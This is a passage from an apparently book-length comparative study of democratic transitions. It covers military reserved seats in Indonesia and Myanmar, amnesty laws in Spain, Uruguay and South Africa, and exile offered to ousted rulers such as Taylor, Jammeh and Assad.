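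In June 2002 a draft amendment would have written the 2009 date into the constitution. Critics feared that this would guarantee the officers their seats until then, but Jakob Tobing, who chaired the drafting committee, told Unidjaja (2002) that the words "at the latest" allowed an earlier exit. In August the Assembly voted to end the reserved seats earlier, in 2004. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that the officers were by then anxious to leave because their presence attracted so much hostility.

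The seats had also lost most of their value. At the same session the Assembly completed the change to direct presidential elections, so its members would no longer choose the president. Army headquarters had at first opposed that change, which ended the army's part in the backroom deals over the presidency. Once it had lost that argument, it had little reason to fight for the seats.

The Assembly's last session with appointed officers ended on 26 September 2004. IndraStra's *Purnawirawan-based Military Reform and Party Development in Indonesia* (2017) reports that 1,047 members of the armed forces left legislatures at all levels that year. They could return to active duty or resign from the military.

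### What the army kept

One senior officer told Mietzner that the main aim of the army's reform programme was to get out of politics, and that the army had done so by leaving the government and reducing its seats. The programme did not mention the territorial commands. Mietzner argues that it removed only a symptom of the army's political power, because the army still had the local units, independent money and skill at mediating between parties that had first won it a place in government in the 1950s.

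In 2000 Indonesia's defence minister, Juwono Sudarsono, estimated that more than 70% of defence spending came from outside the state budget. Some of that money came from businesses, cooperatives and foundations, and some from local units selling protection.

Wahid tried to reform the army's commands. He promoted Agus Wirahadikusumah, a general who wanted to abolish their lowest levels, and in April 2000 the army's leaders approved a trial in selected cities. But Wahid was also dismissing ministers from the parties that had elected him, and by August he needed the army more than it needed him. He moved Wirahadikusumah to a desk job shortly before the Assembly met. The army therefore kept its commands in the same weeks that it accepted dates for leaving parliament.

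General Agus Widjojo's slower plan, to hand the commands' civilian tasks to provincial governments over as long as twenty years, also failed. Other officers protested, and in November 2001 the army closed his office and made him a deputy chairman of the Assembly. The army seems to have placed little value on its place in parliament by then, since it used a post there to sideline him.

Officers also remained largely safe from trial. Military courts kept jurisdiction over soldiers, and a 2000 constitutional amendment made it harder to prosecute past abuses. Leaving the army to run its own affairs had deadly consequences in East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. After the East Timorese voted for independence in 1999, army units and the militias they supported killed at least 1,300 people.

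The officers had reasons to bargain. Students wanted to abolish the army's dual function, and many conservative generals accepted that the army had to adapt to survive. They most feared that civilians would interfere in its internal organization. They also warned that the country might break up, and many politicians came to agree after East Timor left.

The parties' behaviour probably reassured the army most. No party had a majority, so each wanted the army's help against the others, and the large parties avoided campaigning on military reform in 1999. In 2002 and 2003, parties that controlled provincial legislatures kept electing retired generals as governors. In 2004, when the army lost its reserved seats, voters elected Yudhoyono, a retired general, as president with 60.6% of the vote.

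### What has come back

Direct elections also gave Yudhoyono enough authority to discipline the army. In 2005 he replaced Ryamizard Ryacudu, a hardline army chief who had opposed an earlier peace deal in the province of Aceh, and then made peace with the separatists there. The government paid the army 526 billion rupiah, about $50 million, to cover its partial withdrawal. Mietzner estimates that the army would have received about as much if the war had continued. In a later book, as summarized by the Dutch research institute KITLV, he argues that steadier civilian politics after 2004 further marginalized the army.

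Indonesia has since reversed some of these changes. Prabowo Subianto, whom the army discharged in 1998 over the kidnapping of Suharto's opponents, became president in October 2024. In March 2025 parliament revised the armed forces law, raising retirement ages and allowing serving officers to hold posts in fourteen civilian bodies, up from ten, including the Attorney General's Office. The revision further loosened the ban on civilian posts that the army had accepted in 1998, but did not restore the reserved seats. Civil society groups challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. In September 2026 they were still pressing for a decision after about eleven months, according to CNN Indonesia's *Koalisi Sipil Desak MK Segera Putus Uji Materiil UU TNI* (2026).

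The court moved in the other direction on military trials, ruling on 15 October 2026 that soldiers accused of ordinary crimes must face civilian courts. It gave parliament and the government up to two years to rewrite the 1997 military justice law (Putra, *MK Kabulkan Gugatan UU Peradilan Militer*, 2026). Human Rights Watch welcomed the ruling as a major step for justice (*Indonesia*, 2026). The armed forces' deputy commander, Maruli Simanjuntak, replied that military punishments were heavier (CNN Indonesia, *Wakil Panglima TNI Respons Putusan MK*, 2026). That may be true of some sentences, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the army judges its own members. Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of parliament's defence commission, urged colleagues to act without waiting for the deadline (CNN Indonesia, *Komisi I Sebut Revisi UU Peradilan Militer Tak Perlu Tunggu Tenggat MK*, 2026).

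The Assembly had adopted the same principle of civilian trials in August 2000, at the session that set the army's departure dates. Parliament repeated it in the armed forces law of 2004 but suspended it until a new military justice law took effect, and set no deadline for passing that law. The officers gave up their seats ahead of schedule, but twenty-six years after the Assembly's decision parliament still had not passed the law needed for civilian trials. Officers had more to lose from trials than from giving up seats, so the missing deadline may partly reflect their resistance.

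### A quarter of Myanmar's parliament

Myanmar's generals announced a "road map" to democracy in 2003 and had their constitution approved in a stage-managed referendum in 2008. It gave the army three main protections, none with an end date:

- The commander-in-chief appointed a quarter of parliament, 166 of the 664 members of the two houses.
- The main provisions could be changed only with the votes of more than 75% of members, or 499. There were 498 elected members, so even a unanimous elected parliament needed one soldier's vote.
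- The army controlled the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Home affairs included the department that staffed local administration across the country.

Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), boycotted the 2010 election while the regime held her under house arrest, and the army's party won. In the 2012 by-elections the NLD won 43 of 45 seats. In 2015 it won about three-quarters of the elected seats and formed a government.

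Ko Ni, a constitutional lawyer who advised Suu Kyi, had proposed the post of State Counsellor, which ranked above the president and let her govern although she was barred from the presidency. The army could veto constitutional amendments, but the post could be created by an ordinary law, which needed only a simple majority. In January 2016 the generals let it be known that a coup was possible. Fearon and Francois believe that Than Shwe, the retired dictator, probably still had the final say and decided against one. He reportedly told Suu Kyi that it was now her turn.

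Ko Ni next suggested that the NLD use its majority to call a referendum on writing a new constitution, which he was reportedly drafting. On 29 January 2017 a gunman shot him dead at Yangon airport while he was holding his infant grandson. Police arrested four men, and the alleged organizer was a former lieutenant colonel. Many people in Myanmar took the murder as a warning to leave the constitution alone.

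The NLD never called the referendum. It made smaller gains, such as moving the local administration department out of the home affairs ministry in December 2018, at least on paper. In January 2020 it submitted 114 amendments to reduce the army's role, and the officers in parliament defeated them. One, in effect a sunset clause, would have cut the army's share of seats to 15% after the 2020 election, 10% after 2025 and 5% after 2030. It came twelve years too late, when the officers it would remove could already vote it down.

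In November 2020 the NLD won an even larger share of the vote and 396 seats, against 33 for the army's party. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi and other leaders. The army alleged election fraud but never produced evidence. The reserved seats helped give the coup a legal form. The officers in parliament could nominate one of the country's vice-presidents. After soldiers detained the president, the officers' nominee took his place and declared the emergency that transferred power to the commander-in-chief.

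The army responded to peaceful protests with extreme violence, and the protests became an armed revolt and then a civil war. Seeking legitimacy and under pressure from China, the regime held elections in December 2025 and January 2026 in the areas it controlled, which were less than half the country. It banned opposition parties from taking part.

### Why the endings differed

Indonesia's reserved seats had an end date and Myanmar's did not, but the date alone does not explain why Indonesia's officers left, because they agreed to go five years before it. They also had too few votes to block a constitutional amendment, which needed a two-thirds vote in an Assembly where their 38 members held about 5% of the seats. Myanmar's officers could veto amendments on their own.

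If Myanmar's constitution had set an end date for the army's reserved seats, the officers would have needed more than 75% of parliament to keep them longer, and the NLD could have vetoed the extension. A high threshold for amendments protects the default, which in Myanmar was that the soldiers kept their seats. However, the generals might not have accepted an end date in 2008, or might have staged a coup before it arrived.

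Parties the army trusts, which Self emphasizes, explain part of the contrast between Indonesia and Myanmar. But Indonesia's army gave up its seats even though it had cut its formal ties with Golkar, which then finished second in the 1999 election. The army seems to have needed only rival parties that would compete for its favour. In Myanmar, one party dominated elections and had been the army's enemy since 1988, so the army had no one else to bargain with.

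Control of revenue is a weaker explanation, because both armies had it. Fearon and Francois cite an estimate that Myanmar's jade was worth $31 billion in 2014, equal to about half of official national income. If independent income made an army comfortable enough to leave politics, Myanmar's should have left too. Suu Kyi's economic adviser, Sean Turnell, wanted to disperse the economic power of the army's allies, and he says this angered the generals. But Fearon and Francois think it implausible that the NLD provoked the coup by going too far, since it had moved cautiously.

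The speed of the loss fits the outcomes better. Indonesia's army went from 75 seats to 38 to none over six years. It knew each step in advance and could see after each one that politicians still wanted its help. Myanmar's army lost its prospect of returning to government in a single election. That return had looked feasible because, with 166 appointed members, the army needed only 167 of the 498 elected seats, about a third, for a majority in the vote for president. Its party won 33 seats.

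The army had accepted the NLD's landslide in 2015, but by 2020 it could no longer hope that disappointment with the NLD would bring voters back, and even soldiers had voted for the army's opponents. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, was also due to retire in July 2021, when he would turn 65. The prospect of losing his command may have mattered as much as the prospect of the army losing power. Nobody outside a small group of officers knows how much each mattered, and Fearon and Francois concede that the army's secrecy makes its motives hard to establish.

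A comparison of two countries can't show which of these differences was decisive. The most important may be how much each army depended on its seats. By 2002 Indonesia's officers could lose theirs and still keep their commands, businesses and courts. In Myanmar the seats protected the constitution from amendment, and the constitution protected the army's control of ministries, so giving up the seats would have put almost everything else the army held at risk.

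### Before reserving a seat

Anyone drafting such a clause should make sure that the appointed members and their likely allies are too few to block an amendment that removes them. The drafter should also count the votes needed to choose a president, form a government and declare an emergency, because a bloc that looks small in ordinary lawmaking can decide all three. Indonesia's 38 officers could swing a presidential election with barely 5% of the votes.

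The original text should include the end date so that the appointed members cannot vote it down later. Indonesia's wording, "at the latest", is useful because it lets both sides agree to finish early without another amendment. A schedule of reductions like the NLD's would also give officers time to learn whether they are safe without the seats. The first reduction should come while the army can still see that politicians have reasons to cooperate with it.

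Any reform that depends on a later law needs a default that takes effect if the law isn't passed. If in 2000 Indonesia's Assembly had set a date for civilian courts to take over, with or without a new military justice law, inaction by parliament would have favoured the victims instead of the army. It should also be clear whether departing officers can return to their units, as Indonesia's could, because people with another post waiting have less reason to hold on to a seat.

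The opposition should also decide how much the seats matter before offering concessions to remove them. An army with its own income and local commands may give them up for little in return, and civilians who let it control its own reform in exchange, as Habibie did, have probably conceded more than they needed to.

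## Promising not to prosecute

Indonesia's military officers gave up their seats in parliament more easily than their right to be tried in military courts. Outgoing rulers who fear trials usually want an amnesty. Spain, Uruguay and South Africa each passed one soon after their first free election, but the terms were quite different.

| | Spain, 1977 | Uruguay, 1986 | South Africa, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
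| Who could benefit | The regime's opponents and its officials | Soldiers and police | People on any side with a political motive |
| What they had to do | Nothing | Nothing | Apply and disclose everything |
| Who decided whether a crime was covered | Judges | The elected government | A special committee |
| Who approved the law | Parliament | Parliament, then the voters | Parliament, to honour a negotiated promise |

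### Spain's amnesty for both sides

In Spain the opposition asked for the amnesty. After General Francisco Franco died in November 1975, his successors freed prisoners in stages, but some opponents were still in prison or exile when Spaniards elected a parliament on 15 June 1977. The Communists introduced an amnesty bill a month later, and the Basque nationalists had their own. The governing party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, eventually agreed on a joint text with them.

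The first article of that text, in BOE's *Ley 46/1977, de 15 de octubre, de Amnistía* (1977), published by the state gazette, divides political offences by date:

- Before 15 December 1976, the amnesty covers every act with a political aim, whatever its result, which includes killings.
- From then until the June election, the person must also have acted to restore public liberties or to win self-government for one of Spain's peoples.
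- From the election until 6 October 1977, the same test applies, and the act must not have involved serious violence against anyone.

Two clauses in the second article also protect officials and police. One covers offences they may have committed while investigating these acts. The other covers their offences against "the exercise of people's rights" and, as written, sets no date limit or motive requirement of its own. Other articles cancelled political dismissals of workers and reinstated civil servants without back pay.

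The record of the Congreso de los Diputados (1977) for 14 October shows 296 votes for the amnesty law, 2 against, 18 abstentions and one void. Marcelino Camacho, a Communist union leader who had spent years in Franco's prisons, said amnesty had been at the centre of his party's national reconciliation policy since 1956. He asked how people who had been killing each other could be reconciled without erasing that past. The Socialist José María Benegas argued that nobody could build a democracy while keeping a dictatorship's prisoners and exiles. He told Basques that the law covered all their prisoners and exiles.

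Alianza Popular, a party led by former ministers of Franco, abstained on the law that has protected the regime's officials ever since. Its speaker, Antonio Carro, said that political crimes had ceased to exist once the country had voted freely, and that another amnesty would encourage terrorists. People whom the regime's officials had jailed voted for the law gladly. Camacho and Benegas explained their votes without mentioning the two clauses on officials. Xabier Arzalluz, a Basque nationalist, came closer to addressing them when he said there had been terrorism on both sides, including by those in power, and called for an amnesty "from everyone to everyone".

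The army's influence is easier to see in what the left failed to get. Officers whom the regime had expelled from the army, including members of a clandestine democratic group, had their sentences cancelled and their pensions restored but could not return to duty. Camacho and Benegas regretted this, and Donato Fuejo of the small Popular Socialist Party blamed conditions that the "de facto powers" had apparently set. Parliament let the officers return to duty in 1986, when the army was less of a danger.

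Spain's amnesty law of October 1977 freed the remaining political prisoners and helped bring the unions into the economic pacts that the parties were negotiating that month. It didn't bring peace to the Basque Country, where the armed group ETA killed more people in the next three years than in all the years before.

### Whether anyone agreed to forget

Spaniards later spoke of a "pact of forgetting", an unsigned understanding among the parties not to use the civil war and the dictatorship against each other. The political scientist Paloma Aguilar, in *Memory and Amnesia* (2002), argued that vivid memories of the war had made politicians of all parties cautious, and that they tacitly kept the past out of their disputes. The historian Santos Juliá objected that Spaniards had published and argued about the war throughout the transition. In his view, they remembered it well and had decided not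 to let it determine their politics.

The debate of 1977 gives each of them some support. Arzalluz asked openly for "forgetting", and Camacho said the Communists had buried their dead and their resentments, so leaders of the defeated side did make a public undertaking. But the only terms they voted on concerned courts and jobs. The law didn't stop historians from publishing or families from opening graves, and some families opened them in the late 1970s. O'Donnell and Schmitter's definition of a pact requires an explicit agreement, so the amnesty was a pact but the silence probably wasn't. Politicians could therefore drop the silence whenever they liked, and they came under pressure to do so from about 2000, when grandchildren of the dead began a new wave of exhumations.

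The Historical Memory Law of 2007 declared Franco's political courts illegitimate but did not annul their sentences. It subsidized exhumations by families' associations and left the amnesty in place.

The next year Baltasar Garzón, the judge whose warrant had led British police to arrest Pinochet in London, opened an inquiry into the disappearance of more than 114,000 people during the war and the dictatorship. He reasoned that an amnesty for past acts could not cover a disappearance, which continues until the victim is found, and that no amnesty could cover crimes against humanity. Prosecutors contested his jurisdiction, and he gave up the case within weeks. Far-right groups then accused him of knowingly exceeding his powers. In February 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted him but held that he had misread the law and that judges remained bound by the amnesty. The court had removed him from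 the bench earlier that month over wiretaps in a corruption case.

The Democratic Memory Law of 2022 annulled the sentences and made the state responsible for finding the dead. It also required courts to interpret every Spanish law, including the amnesty, in line with international law, which allows neither amnesties nor time limits for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture. In 2023 a Madrid judge heard testimony from a man who said Franco's police had tortured him, which campaigners described as a first. But by late 2025 no Spanish court had convicted anyone for the dictatorship's crimes. Article 9 of the 1977 law gives only judges the power to apply it, and most of them still hold that the amnesty, the expiry of time limits or the ban on retroactive punishment prevents a trial. Suspects may die before the courts allow trials, since a policeman who was 25 when Franco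 died turned 75 in 2025.

### What the officers heard at the Naval Club

Uruguay's generals negotiated their exit in August 1984 at the Naval Club in Montevideo with the Colorado Party, the left-wing Frente Amplio and the small Civic Union. The National Party stayed away, partly because the army was holding its leader, Wilson Ferreira, in prison. The only written record of the talks is a decree setting the terms of the transition, and Uruguayans have argued ever since about whether the parties promised the military immunity. Ruiz (2013) collects the testimony in *El silencio fue casi una virtud*.

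Enrique Tarigo, who attended the talks and later became vice-president, said that nobody had mentioned human rights violations. He believed the officers had hoped to protect themselves by widening the jurisdiction of military courts, which they failed to get, and that raising the subject would have broken up the talks. President Julio María Sanguinetti of the Colorado Party also denied that there was any clause, express or tacit, but added that by "the logic of the facts" an agreed exit implied that neither side would hold the other to account. The National Party said that the other parties had agreed to impunity.

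The army's position at the time was not entirely clear either. *Continuidad de viejas prácticas* (2021) quotes a January 1984 military intelligence document that called "no revisionism" an irreducible objective of the armed forces. The document is good evidence of what the officers wanted, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed. As he left the club, the army commander, Hugo Medina, said officers who had acted dishonestly or on their own account could face justice, while those who had followed orders would have the army's full support. When asked, he said soldiers would accept trial in civilian courts.

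A UN Human Rights Committee document from a later case about Gregorio Álvarez, the last military president, states that the pact provided for both the 1985 amnesty for political prisoners and the 1986 law for the military. That passage seems to come from the part of the decision that repeats the complainant's version, so it is weak evidence against Tarigo's account.

Tarigo's version seems the most likely, because all the negotiators had reason to avoid the question. Silence let the generals tell their officers they were safe and the politicians tell voters they had conceded nothing. It also postponed the quarrel until the courts called the first witnesses.

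### The Expiry Law

By late 1986 Uruguayans had filed more than 700 complaints, and in November the Supreme Court gave civilian courts jurisdiction over them. Word spread that officers would refuse to appear. During the Senate debate, Gonzalo Aguirre of the National Party said the army commander had the summonses locked in his safe. Parliament passed the Law on the Expiry of the Punitive Claim of the State on 22 December, the day the first officers were due in court.

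Ferreira's party wrote the law after boycotting the Naval Club talks, and the Frente Amplio, which had taken part in them, voted against it. Four months earlier Ferreira had attacked a Colorado bill for a complete amnesty. He rejected the argument that officers deserved the same treatment as political prisoners, pointing out that the prisoners had already endured years of inhuman treatment, often just for their opinions. Ruiz thinks the party changed course because it was convinced that the army would defy the courts and wanted the parties at the Naval Club to bear the blame. The drafters wrote that accusation into the first article. In the official text, IMPO's *Ley de Caducidad de la Pretension Punitiva del Estado* (1986), parliament "recognizes" that the state's power to punish has expired because of the logic of the facts created by the 1984 agreement.

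Carlos Julio Pereyra, a senator from the same party, voted against the main articles. He recalled that in 1972 he had reluctantly supported a state security law because colleagues told him it would prevent a coup. The coup came the next year, and the military used the law against civilians. *Ley de caducidad* (Marchesi, Bardazano and colleagues, 2013) says it is still hard to say how serious the threat of defiance was in 1986, or how far Sanguinetti exploited it. The 1986 law ended the confrontation, but nobody can tell whether the army would otherwise have done more than refuse a summons.

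The law left some room for prosecution and investigation. It covered crimes that soldiers and police had committed for political motives or in the course of duty, but not crimes committed for money. A judge who received a complaint had to ask the government whether the law applied, and had to close the case if the government said it did. Article 4 required the government to investigate what had happened to people who had disappeared.

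Opponents first tried to repeal the law by referendum. They submitted 634,702 signatures. The Electoral Court at first accepted too few, but after protests it approved enough to pass the threshold of 555,701. On 16 April 1989, voters kept the law by 1,082,508 votes to 799,109, about 56% to 41% of the ballots. Marchesi and colleagues give 57% for keeping it, excluding blank and spoiled votes. The campaign had asked people to sign "so that the people decide", and on the night of the vote the Comisión Nacional Pro-Referéndum (1989) announced that everyone must respect the result.

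### How a government emptied the law without repealing it

For some years after the vote, people hardly discussed the subject. From 1996, relatives of the disappeared marched every year to demand the truth, citing the fourth article of the law they had failed to repeal. President Jorge Batlle, of the Colorado Party, set up a commission in 2000 that produced a thin report. Tabaré Vázquez, who became the Frente Amplio's first president in 2005, sent archaeologists into military bases, where they had found four bodies by 2013.

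Vázquez had promised to leave the law in force, but it let the government decide which cases it covered, so he could read it narrowly. His government held that the law did not protect civilians, senior commanders or anyone who had committed crimes abroad, and that courts should determine a suspect's motive. Judges then jailed about twenty people, including Álvarez and Juan María Bordaberry, the elected president who had carried out the 1973 coup with the army. Although each person is either protected or not, a government can narrow an amnesty gradually by excluding one category of people at a time. The drafters of 1986 had presumably trusted the government of the day more than the judges, and leaving the decision to the government worked for as long as the Colorado and National parties, whose votes had passed the law, held the presidency.

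In October 2009 opponents forced a second vote, on annulling the law through a constitutional amendment. They won 47.9% but needed more than half of everyone who voted. There was only a ballot paper for "yes", so anyone who voted without including it counted against the change. That same month, the Supreme Court declared the law unconstitutional, but only for the case before it. The court had upheld the law in 1988 by three votes to two.

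The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued the more general ruling in *Case Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011). It held that the Expiry Law had no legal effect where it blocked the investigation and punishment of grave abuses. It also ordered the state to open its archives on the dictatorship, according to EHRAC's *Gelman v. Uruguay*. The case concerned María Claudia García, whom Argentine soldiers seized in Buenos Aires in 1976, when she was 19 and seven months pregnant. She was taken secretly to Montevideo, where she gave birth before her captors killed her. They gave the baby to a police officer's family. The child's grandfather, the poet Juan Gelman, traced his granddaughter in 2000.

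That October parliament passed Law 18.831, which restored the state's power to punish these crimes and declared that no time limit applied to them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court ruled the law's central provisions unconstitutional because they were retroactive. Marchesi and colleagues, writing that year, thought the ruling had probably ended the chances of a trial. Abrahan Mazzolenni (2020), in *El discurso de la impunidad y los derechos humanos en la transición*, still saw almost no progress in the courts nine years after Law 18.831.

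Both judgments now look too pessimistic. Prosecutors argued that a time limit cannot run against people whom the law prevents from acting, and many judges agreed. A specialized prosecutor's office opened in 2018 and has since won convictions, mostly of very old men. In a later case about three killings and two disappearances, Uruguay told the Inter-American Court that most of the suspects were already in prison.

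### South Africa's price for amnesty

South Africa's negotiators promised amnesty first and left its conditions for later. The closing passage of the interim constitution, which Peace Accords Matrix reproduces, provides that "amnesty shall be granted" for acts with political objectives committed in the conflicts of the past. Parliament was to choose a cut-off date earlier than 6 December 1993 and decide on criteria and procedures. The passage does not mention disclosure, although the ANC's executive had wanted it a year earlier. Parliament wrote the criteria in 1995, when the ANC had a majority, so the outgoing government's opponents set the conditions of the amnesty it had been promised.

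Under the 1995 law, applicants had to describe a specific crime, show that it had a political objective and disclose everything relevant, but they did not have to express remorse. An amnesty ended civil claims as well as criminal liability. Anyone who lied or missed the deadline could still be prosecuted. The families of Steve Biko and other murdered activists challenged the law because it took away their right to go to court. In 1996 the Constitutional Court ruled against them. It held that the constitution had authorized the loss of this right, and that without amnesty perpetrators would have no reason to tell the truth.

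The usual count is 849 amnesties from 7,112 applications, though later decisions brought the total to over a thousand. The committee refused most of the rest, many of them from ordinary prisoners whose crimes had no political purpose. Far more police officers than soldiers applied, probably because the police faced a greater risk of conviction. In 1996 a court gave Eugene de Kock, the commander of a police death squad, two life sentences, so colleagues he might name had good reason to confess first. The same year, another court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and his co-accused of murder, and senior officers could conclude that they were safe if they stayed silent.

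The design therefore depended on prosecuting those who did not seek amnesty, and the state rarely did so. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, but almost nothing happened for well over a decade. Vusi Pikoli, a former head of the prosecuting authority, later said under oath that ministers had interfered. Critics suspect that ANC leaders feared trials over their own side's wartime acts, since courts had set aside a blanket amnesty for 37 of those leaders. That would fit Nalepa's finding that new leaders with something to hide leave their predecessors alone.

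In January 2025 a group of survivors and relatives sued the government over the delay. President Cyril Ramaphosa, who had negotiated for the ANC in 1992, responded by setting up a commission of inquiry under a retired judge, Sisi Khampepe, to find out whether anyone had blocked the cases. South African officials had failed to carry out the threat of prosecution that was supposed to accompany the promise of immunity, so people who had refused the bargain ended up about as safe as those who had confessed in public. In Spain and Uruguay, by contrast, governments and judges gradually weakened the promise itself.

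Unlike the other two laws, conditional amnesty still let families learn who had killed their relatives, and sometimes where the bodies were, while witnesses were alive. But an outgoing elite will probably prefer a blanket amnesty, and a conditional one may be possible only where the parties agree to settle the details after the election, as they did in South Africa.

### Whether voters can waive a victim's rights

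Uruguay's amnesty had stronger democratic credentials than most. An elected parliament passed it, and voters twice declined to overturn it. The Inter-American Court had already condemned amnesties in Peru, Chile and Brazil, but those came from authoritarian governments or, in Peru's case, from a congress controlled by the president.

In the Gelman judgment, the court held that majority approval does not by itself make a law legitimate under international law. The protection of human rights limits what majorities may decide, especially where the abuses are grave. The court judged the amnesty by its purpose, which was to leave such abuses unpunished, regardless of whether a junta, a parliament or the voters had adopted it.

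Gargarella (2015), in *Democracy and Rights in Gelman v. Uruguay*, gives the best reply. He measures a law's democratic legitimacy by how many people took part in making it and how openly they debated it. By that measure, a dictatorship's pardon for itself ranks at the bottom and Uruguay's law ranks well above it, a difference that a court ignores if it treats them alike. People disagree in good faith about what rights require, including whether they require prison, and he sees no reason why a few judges should settle that question for a country that has argued about it for years. His colleague Victor Abramovich objects that Uruguay also chose democratically to join the human rights treaty and accept the court. Gargarella answers that creating a court only begins the debate about what it may decide.

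That answer is fair up to a point, but the votes are too weak as evidence to support it fully. In 1989 people voted less than two and a half years after the army had threatened to defy the courts, and before the state had acknowledged any of the disappearances. Macarena Gelman, the daughter of María Claudia García, was twelve and didn't know who she was, so voters were giving up a claim she didn't know she had. By 2009 the threat had gone and far more was known, which makes that vote better evidence of what Uruguayans wanted. But it shows only that the campaign fell about two points short under a rule that counted voters who gave no answer as a "no".

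Separating punishment from investigation may help. States often forgo punishment through pardons and time limits, and a majority that accepts this for the sake of peace gives up something that belongs at least partly to the public. It is harder to see how that majority can give up a daughter's own claim to learn who her mother was. The Expiry Law let a government close a criminal case before anyone had established the facts, and left the search for the disappeared to the same government. A law that spared officers prison but required them to testify would have been easier to defend before the court, though Uruguay's officers might well have refused that too.

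## Offering exile

An amnesty protects a former ruler only while judges and governments at home respect it. A ruler who goes into exile depends on the host government instead, and his successors can't easily reach him without its help. Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*, calls leaving the country the best exit guarantee a leader can have, because his safety no longer depends on the opposition keeping its word. But the host government could still break its own promise to protect him, so exile doesn't solve the commitment problem.

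Yahya Jammeh of Gambia received unusually explicit terms for exile in January 2017. He had lost an election and refused to step down, and West African governments were threatening to send troops. As Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch recount in *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (2017), the regional bloc ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations jointly pledged to respect his "security and rights" and promised that no country would suffer for giving him "African hospitality". The pledge also covered his family, their lawfully acquired property and his freedom to return. Jammeh flew to Equatorial Guinea, and the new government soon announced that about $11 million was missing from the treasury.

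Exile suits a ruler who has no party or army that would outlast him. Indonesia's generals could retire among fellow officers, and South Africa's National Party could keep its seats in parliament. A personal dictator's guards and judges obey him because he is in office, so he can hardly rely on a promise that depends on them once he leaves. Exile also spares the opposition from giving up ministries or vetoes, but it protects only the ruler's household.

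Exile may not remove the ruler for good. *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa, 2022) tracks 91 leaders who went into exile between 1970 and 2014. Almost half kept some influence over politics at home, and 58% eventually returned, after an average of six and a half years. Saudi Arabia barred Tunisia's Ben Ali from political activity after taking him in, and an opposition might want to ask for the same condition.

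### Why fewer rulers now accept

Exile used to be open to almost any leader. Idi Amin, whose regime killed some 300,000 Ugandans, fled in 1979 as his enemies closed in on the capital, and he retired to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Muammar Gaddafi, by contrast, refused asylum in 2011. Krcmaric thinks foreign prosecutions explain the difference and dates the change to 1998, because that year governments signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court (ICC) and British police arrested Pinochet.

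Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders before 1998, but have been about six times less likely to do so since then. The 2014 version of the paper, which put the figure at seven, used one observation for each year that a leader held power, with 5,257 from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. It counted leaders as responsible for atrocities from the year in which state agents began a campaign that intentionally killed at least 1,000 noncombatants. It controlled for the intensity of any war, attempts to overthrow the government, democracy and closeness to the West. A separate test that made no assumption about when the change happened dated it to 1997.

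Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* finds that since 1998, a civil war has been half as likely to end if a culpable leader is in power. It also finds that leaders in general have become more than six times less likely to begin a mass killing, which Krcmaric attributes to their wish to keep exile available. If both findings are right, the threat of prosecution prevents some mass killings but leads those who have already committed one to keep fighting longer.

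The evidence on exile is better than the evidence for the other two findings, but it still rests on few cases. *The Mechanism*, the book's chapter on exile, describes Liberia's Charles Taylor as one of the few culpable leaders who went into exile after 1998. In the 2014 version, the margin of error runs from culpable leaders being about one and a half times less likely than others to go into exile to their being more than forty times less likely. The end of the Cold War could also explain the result, because it gave Washington and Moscow fewer reasons to shelter old clients. Krcmaric checked this by looking only at 1989 to 1997 and found no difference between culpable leaders and others, though nine years is a short period for detecting one.

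The result on civil wars is less certain. In the 2014 version, wars under culpable leaders already tended to last longer before 1998, though not by enough to rule out chance. The difference was larger after 1998, but an increase of that size would appear by chance nearly one time in five, compared with about one in forty for the exile result. The finding on mass killings compares all leaders before 1998 with all leaders afterwards, so anything else that made governments less violent in the later period could have produced it.

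Kubota and colleagues found no sign that leaders who went into exile after the late 1990s had better human rights records than earlier exiles. We would expect better records if the worst offenders had stopped leaving. But the comparison leaves out leaders who stayed and fought, so it can't settle whether that happened.

Rebel leaders seem to react in the opposite way. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim tracked 434 of them, 93 of whom went into exile. Those responsible for serious abuses were about 1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to flee each year if their country's law required punishment for war crimes or if the ICC was active there. A president is fairly safe from foreign courts while he holds power, but a rebel is in danger at home, and limits on amnesty remove one of his main reasons to stay.

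A ruler who has agreed to step down is in much the same position as the rebel leaders Kim studied. If courts at home may overturn his amnesty, as they did in Uruguay, exile could be the only personal guarantee left. But he will have fewer places to go. Kim also found that, since 1998, culpable rebel leaders have avoided countries whose laws let courts try foreigners for war crimes committed elsewhere.

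### What the hosts did

| Ruler | Host | Host in the ICC? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Taylor, Liberia | Nigeria, 2003 | Yes | Nigeria handed him over in 2006 |
| Ben Ali, Tunisia | Saudi Arabia, 2011 | No | He died there in 2019 |
| Yahya Jammeh, Gambia | Equatorial Guinea, 2017 | No | He was still there almost eight years later |
| Sheikh Hasina, Bangladesh | India, 2024 | No | India was still examining Dhaka's request in November 2026 |
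| Bashar al-Assad, Syria | Russia, 2024 | No | Russia refused again in October 2026 to give him up |

Charles Taylor left Liberia in August 2003, with rebels besieging his capital. A UN-backed court in Sierra Leone had already indicted him, but President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria gave him asylum and announced that he would not surrender him to an international court. Some of the governments that had helped arrange the deal then demanded that Obasanjo hand Taylor over, and George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria acted. But Obasanjo had also said that he would consider a request from an elected Liberian government. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, Liberia's new president, made that request in March 2006, and the court later sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison. The arrangement probably still benefited Liberians, since Taylor's departure helped end the war and they had held an election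 before he came back, but his handover gave later rulers less reason to accept a similar offer.

Gaddafi's prospects abroad were worse. The ICC issued a warrant for him in June 2011, during the war, and no host could credibly promise to resist the Western governments that wanted him tried. Ben Ali had left Tunisia that January, and Krcmaric suggests he felt safe doing so because he had not used overwhelming force against the protesters. But Ben Ali's subordinates had deserted him, while Gaddafi still had an army, and that difference may explain as much about why Ben Ali left and Gaddafi stayed.

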